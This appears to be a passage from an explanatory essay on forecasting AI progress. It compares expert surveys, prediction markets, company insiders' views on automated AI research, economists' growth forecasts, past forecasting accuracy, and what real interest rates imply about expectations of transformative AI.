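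Metaculus forecasters expect general AI about twenty years earlier, partly because their question depends on passing specific tests. Manifold's play-money market on the same question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, lists one of them. The system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. A system could pass this test and still be worse at accountancy than a good accountant. People who choose to forecast AI in their spare time may also expect faster progress than a panel recruited from several professions.

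The Metaculus date is also unstable, so a forecaster who adopts the current median should expect to revise it by years. The median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025. By October 2025 it had moved to June 2033, and by July 2026 it was back in 2030. On an easier question about "weakly general" AI, the median moved from June 2028 to September 2027 in just over a month.

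### How wording moves the date

The 69-year gap between the researchers' two dates is largely due to how the questions were worded. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet a gap of more than 60 years appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the two groups went through different steps. Those who answered about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing people, although the question was only about what would be possible.

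A second change in wording moved the date by 17 years. Half the researchers were asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was around 2040. The others were asked to estimate the chance for given years, and their answers implied a date around 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight.

Comparing surveys with the same wording avoids much of this problem. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. These shifts are good evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress, even though neither wording gives a reliable date.

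### Forecasts from inside the AI companies

Clark based his forecast on public test results, not on unreleased models. In one test, the share of real software problems that AI solved rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent in 2026. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

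He thinks AI can't yet produce radically new ideas, but that most AI research consists of making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI that does only this could still improve itself, though more slowly than AI that also has original ideas.

The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark puts the chance at 30 percent by 2027. Assuming that means the end of 2027, his two figures imply that the chance of such a system by the end of 2028 would fall from 60 to 43 percent if 2027 ended without one.

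Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked at why people inside and outside leading AI companies disagree. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at those companies and nine academics. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

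Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. They regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture where criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One participant said that anyone who raised self-improving AI at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

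Neither group is neutral. Believers in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and the companies gain from investors' excitement. But company staff also see new models first. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies not to release models that can do AI research, so outsiders may increasingly judge progress from older systems.

The interviews are more useful for these reasons than for the proportions, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 took part, ten of whom came through professional contacts or recommendations. The divide also isn't complete. Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues together with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

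### Why economists expect ordinary growth

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth cited a survey in which experts expected growth of 2.1 percent a year to 2100. The survey had no questions about AI or extreme outcomes, so the answers don't show how likely the experts thought a takeoff was.

Karger and colleagues asked economists and AI specialists to estimate the likelihood of three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent, and AI specialists put it at 62 percent. Even the slow scenario has AI doing half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, so respondents who expected less had no lower scenario to choose.

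The two groups differed more about the economy. If progress is rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2045–2049, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3 percent. Output would double in about 20 years at the first rate and 13 at the second. But opinions varied more within each group than between them. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy concerned how very capable AI would affect it, not how soon such AI would arrive.

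The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarizes the economists' reasons for their forecasts. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected ageing populations, lower immigration and shortages of chips and energy to hold growth back. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, because none ever has.

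The comparison with electricity is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one to expect growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. By then, firms would have had more than fifteen years to adopt machines that could do most human work. Growth that low would require large parts of the economy to be hard to automate, or governments to restrict automation. Even so, the AI specialists' forecast of 5.3 percent is also far below the 30 percent that defines explosive growth, so low forecasts aren't limited to economists.

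The medians don't show how likely respondents think explosive growth is. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave growth above 7 percent about a one in ten chance. Economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance, so the chance of reaching such growth this way is about 1.4 percent. That figure excludes the possibility that AI reaches the same level in 2035 instead of 2030. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they capped growth at 10 percent, so their summary doesn't distinguish 11 percent from 30 percent. Only 121 qualified experts completed the survey, out of nearly 4,900 contacted.

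### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and specialists had given them 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

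Later panels made similar mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though on only 15 problems. In April 2026, when the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute reports that METR measured just over three hours on 8 May, before that survey closed.

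The same experts didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Reaching that from 1.5 hours implies the horizon doubles roughly every two years. METR's 50 percent horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so the experts were predicting a severe slowdown.

Forecasts about AI in mathematics show how quickly opinion can change. In 2023, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question in August and September 2025, but also counted solutions that AI substantially helped with. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance of happening by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

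Some forecasts were too slow, but others were close. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions around the start of that year from 421 people, many of whom worked in AI and already expected human-level AI by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

AI company leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict progress too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five and marked four of them wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges the leaders more kindly, finding that what they expected in six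 months typically took six to 18. Both findings can be true, because a prediction with a deadline fails even if the event comes only a few months late. If Clark's longer forecast also took one to three times as long as expected, fully automated AI research would come between the end of 2028 and 2034.

Forecasters made larger errors in the opposite direction on technologies that need new plants and equipment, overestimating progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar contrast in 69 resolved questions from an earlier set of AI forecasts. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high,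 though that could have been chance.

This record justifies moving the panel's AGI date earlier, but not raising output forecasts by the same amount. The correction should also be modest, because the misses aren't independent. Much of the error in forecasting test results comes from one unexpectedly fast period of progress in language models.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had no clear relationship with their beliefs about catastrophic risks this century, so picking the most accurate forecasters doesn't settle the long-run question. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, and even the group's median didn't clearly beat it. This supports predicting when AI advances will happen by extrapolating AI's own trends, at least over a few years.

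AI systems may soon provide better forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Their skill is less certain on the conditional questions that matter most for forecasting takeoff, such as how fast output would grow if AI could do all research.

### What interest rates imply

Investors risk their own money on the future, so market prices offer another test. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation, were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years. Their argument has three premises:

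1. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to kill them.
2. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
3. Investors who foresaw either outcome could profit by betting on higher rates, and their bets would raise long-term rates in advance.

In a standard model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus a constant, often about 1, times the growth rate of consumption. If impatience is 1 percent and the constant is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

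Even an uncertain prospect of takeoff can lower bond prices. Suppose investors see a chance p that output explodes or humanity dies out well before a bond matures. In either case the repayment would be worth almost nothing to them, so they will pay only about 1 − p times the usual price. For a bond that lasts T years, this raises the annual yield by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of explosion or extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
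|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5 percent in January 2023 and about 2.5 percent for much of 2025. If AI caused the whole rise, it would correspond to an added chance of roughly one in four of explosive economic growth or extinction within thirty years. Ten-year yields rose by a little over half a percentage point, which would correspond to an added chance of about 6 percent within ten years. Large government deficits and central bank bond sales probably explain much of the rise, so investors probably had lower chances in mind.

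Some direct evidence also goes against the idea that AI is pushing interest rates up. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term yields tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors think explosive growth was more likely, yields should have risen.

One objection is that the argument treats everyone as sharing the gains. If workers expect AI to cut their wages while a few owners become rich, they may save more, which would push interest rates down. Another objection is that investors who expect a takeoff may be too few to move the government bond market. They would also have little reason to bet on extinction, since they couldn't spend the winnings.

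Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth within ten years, but weak evidence that they are right. Bond traders have no special knowledge of AI research, and even specialists have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.
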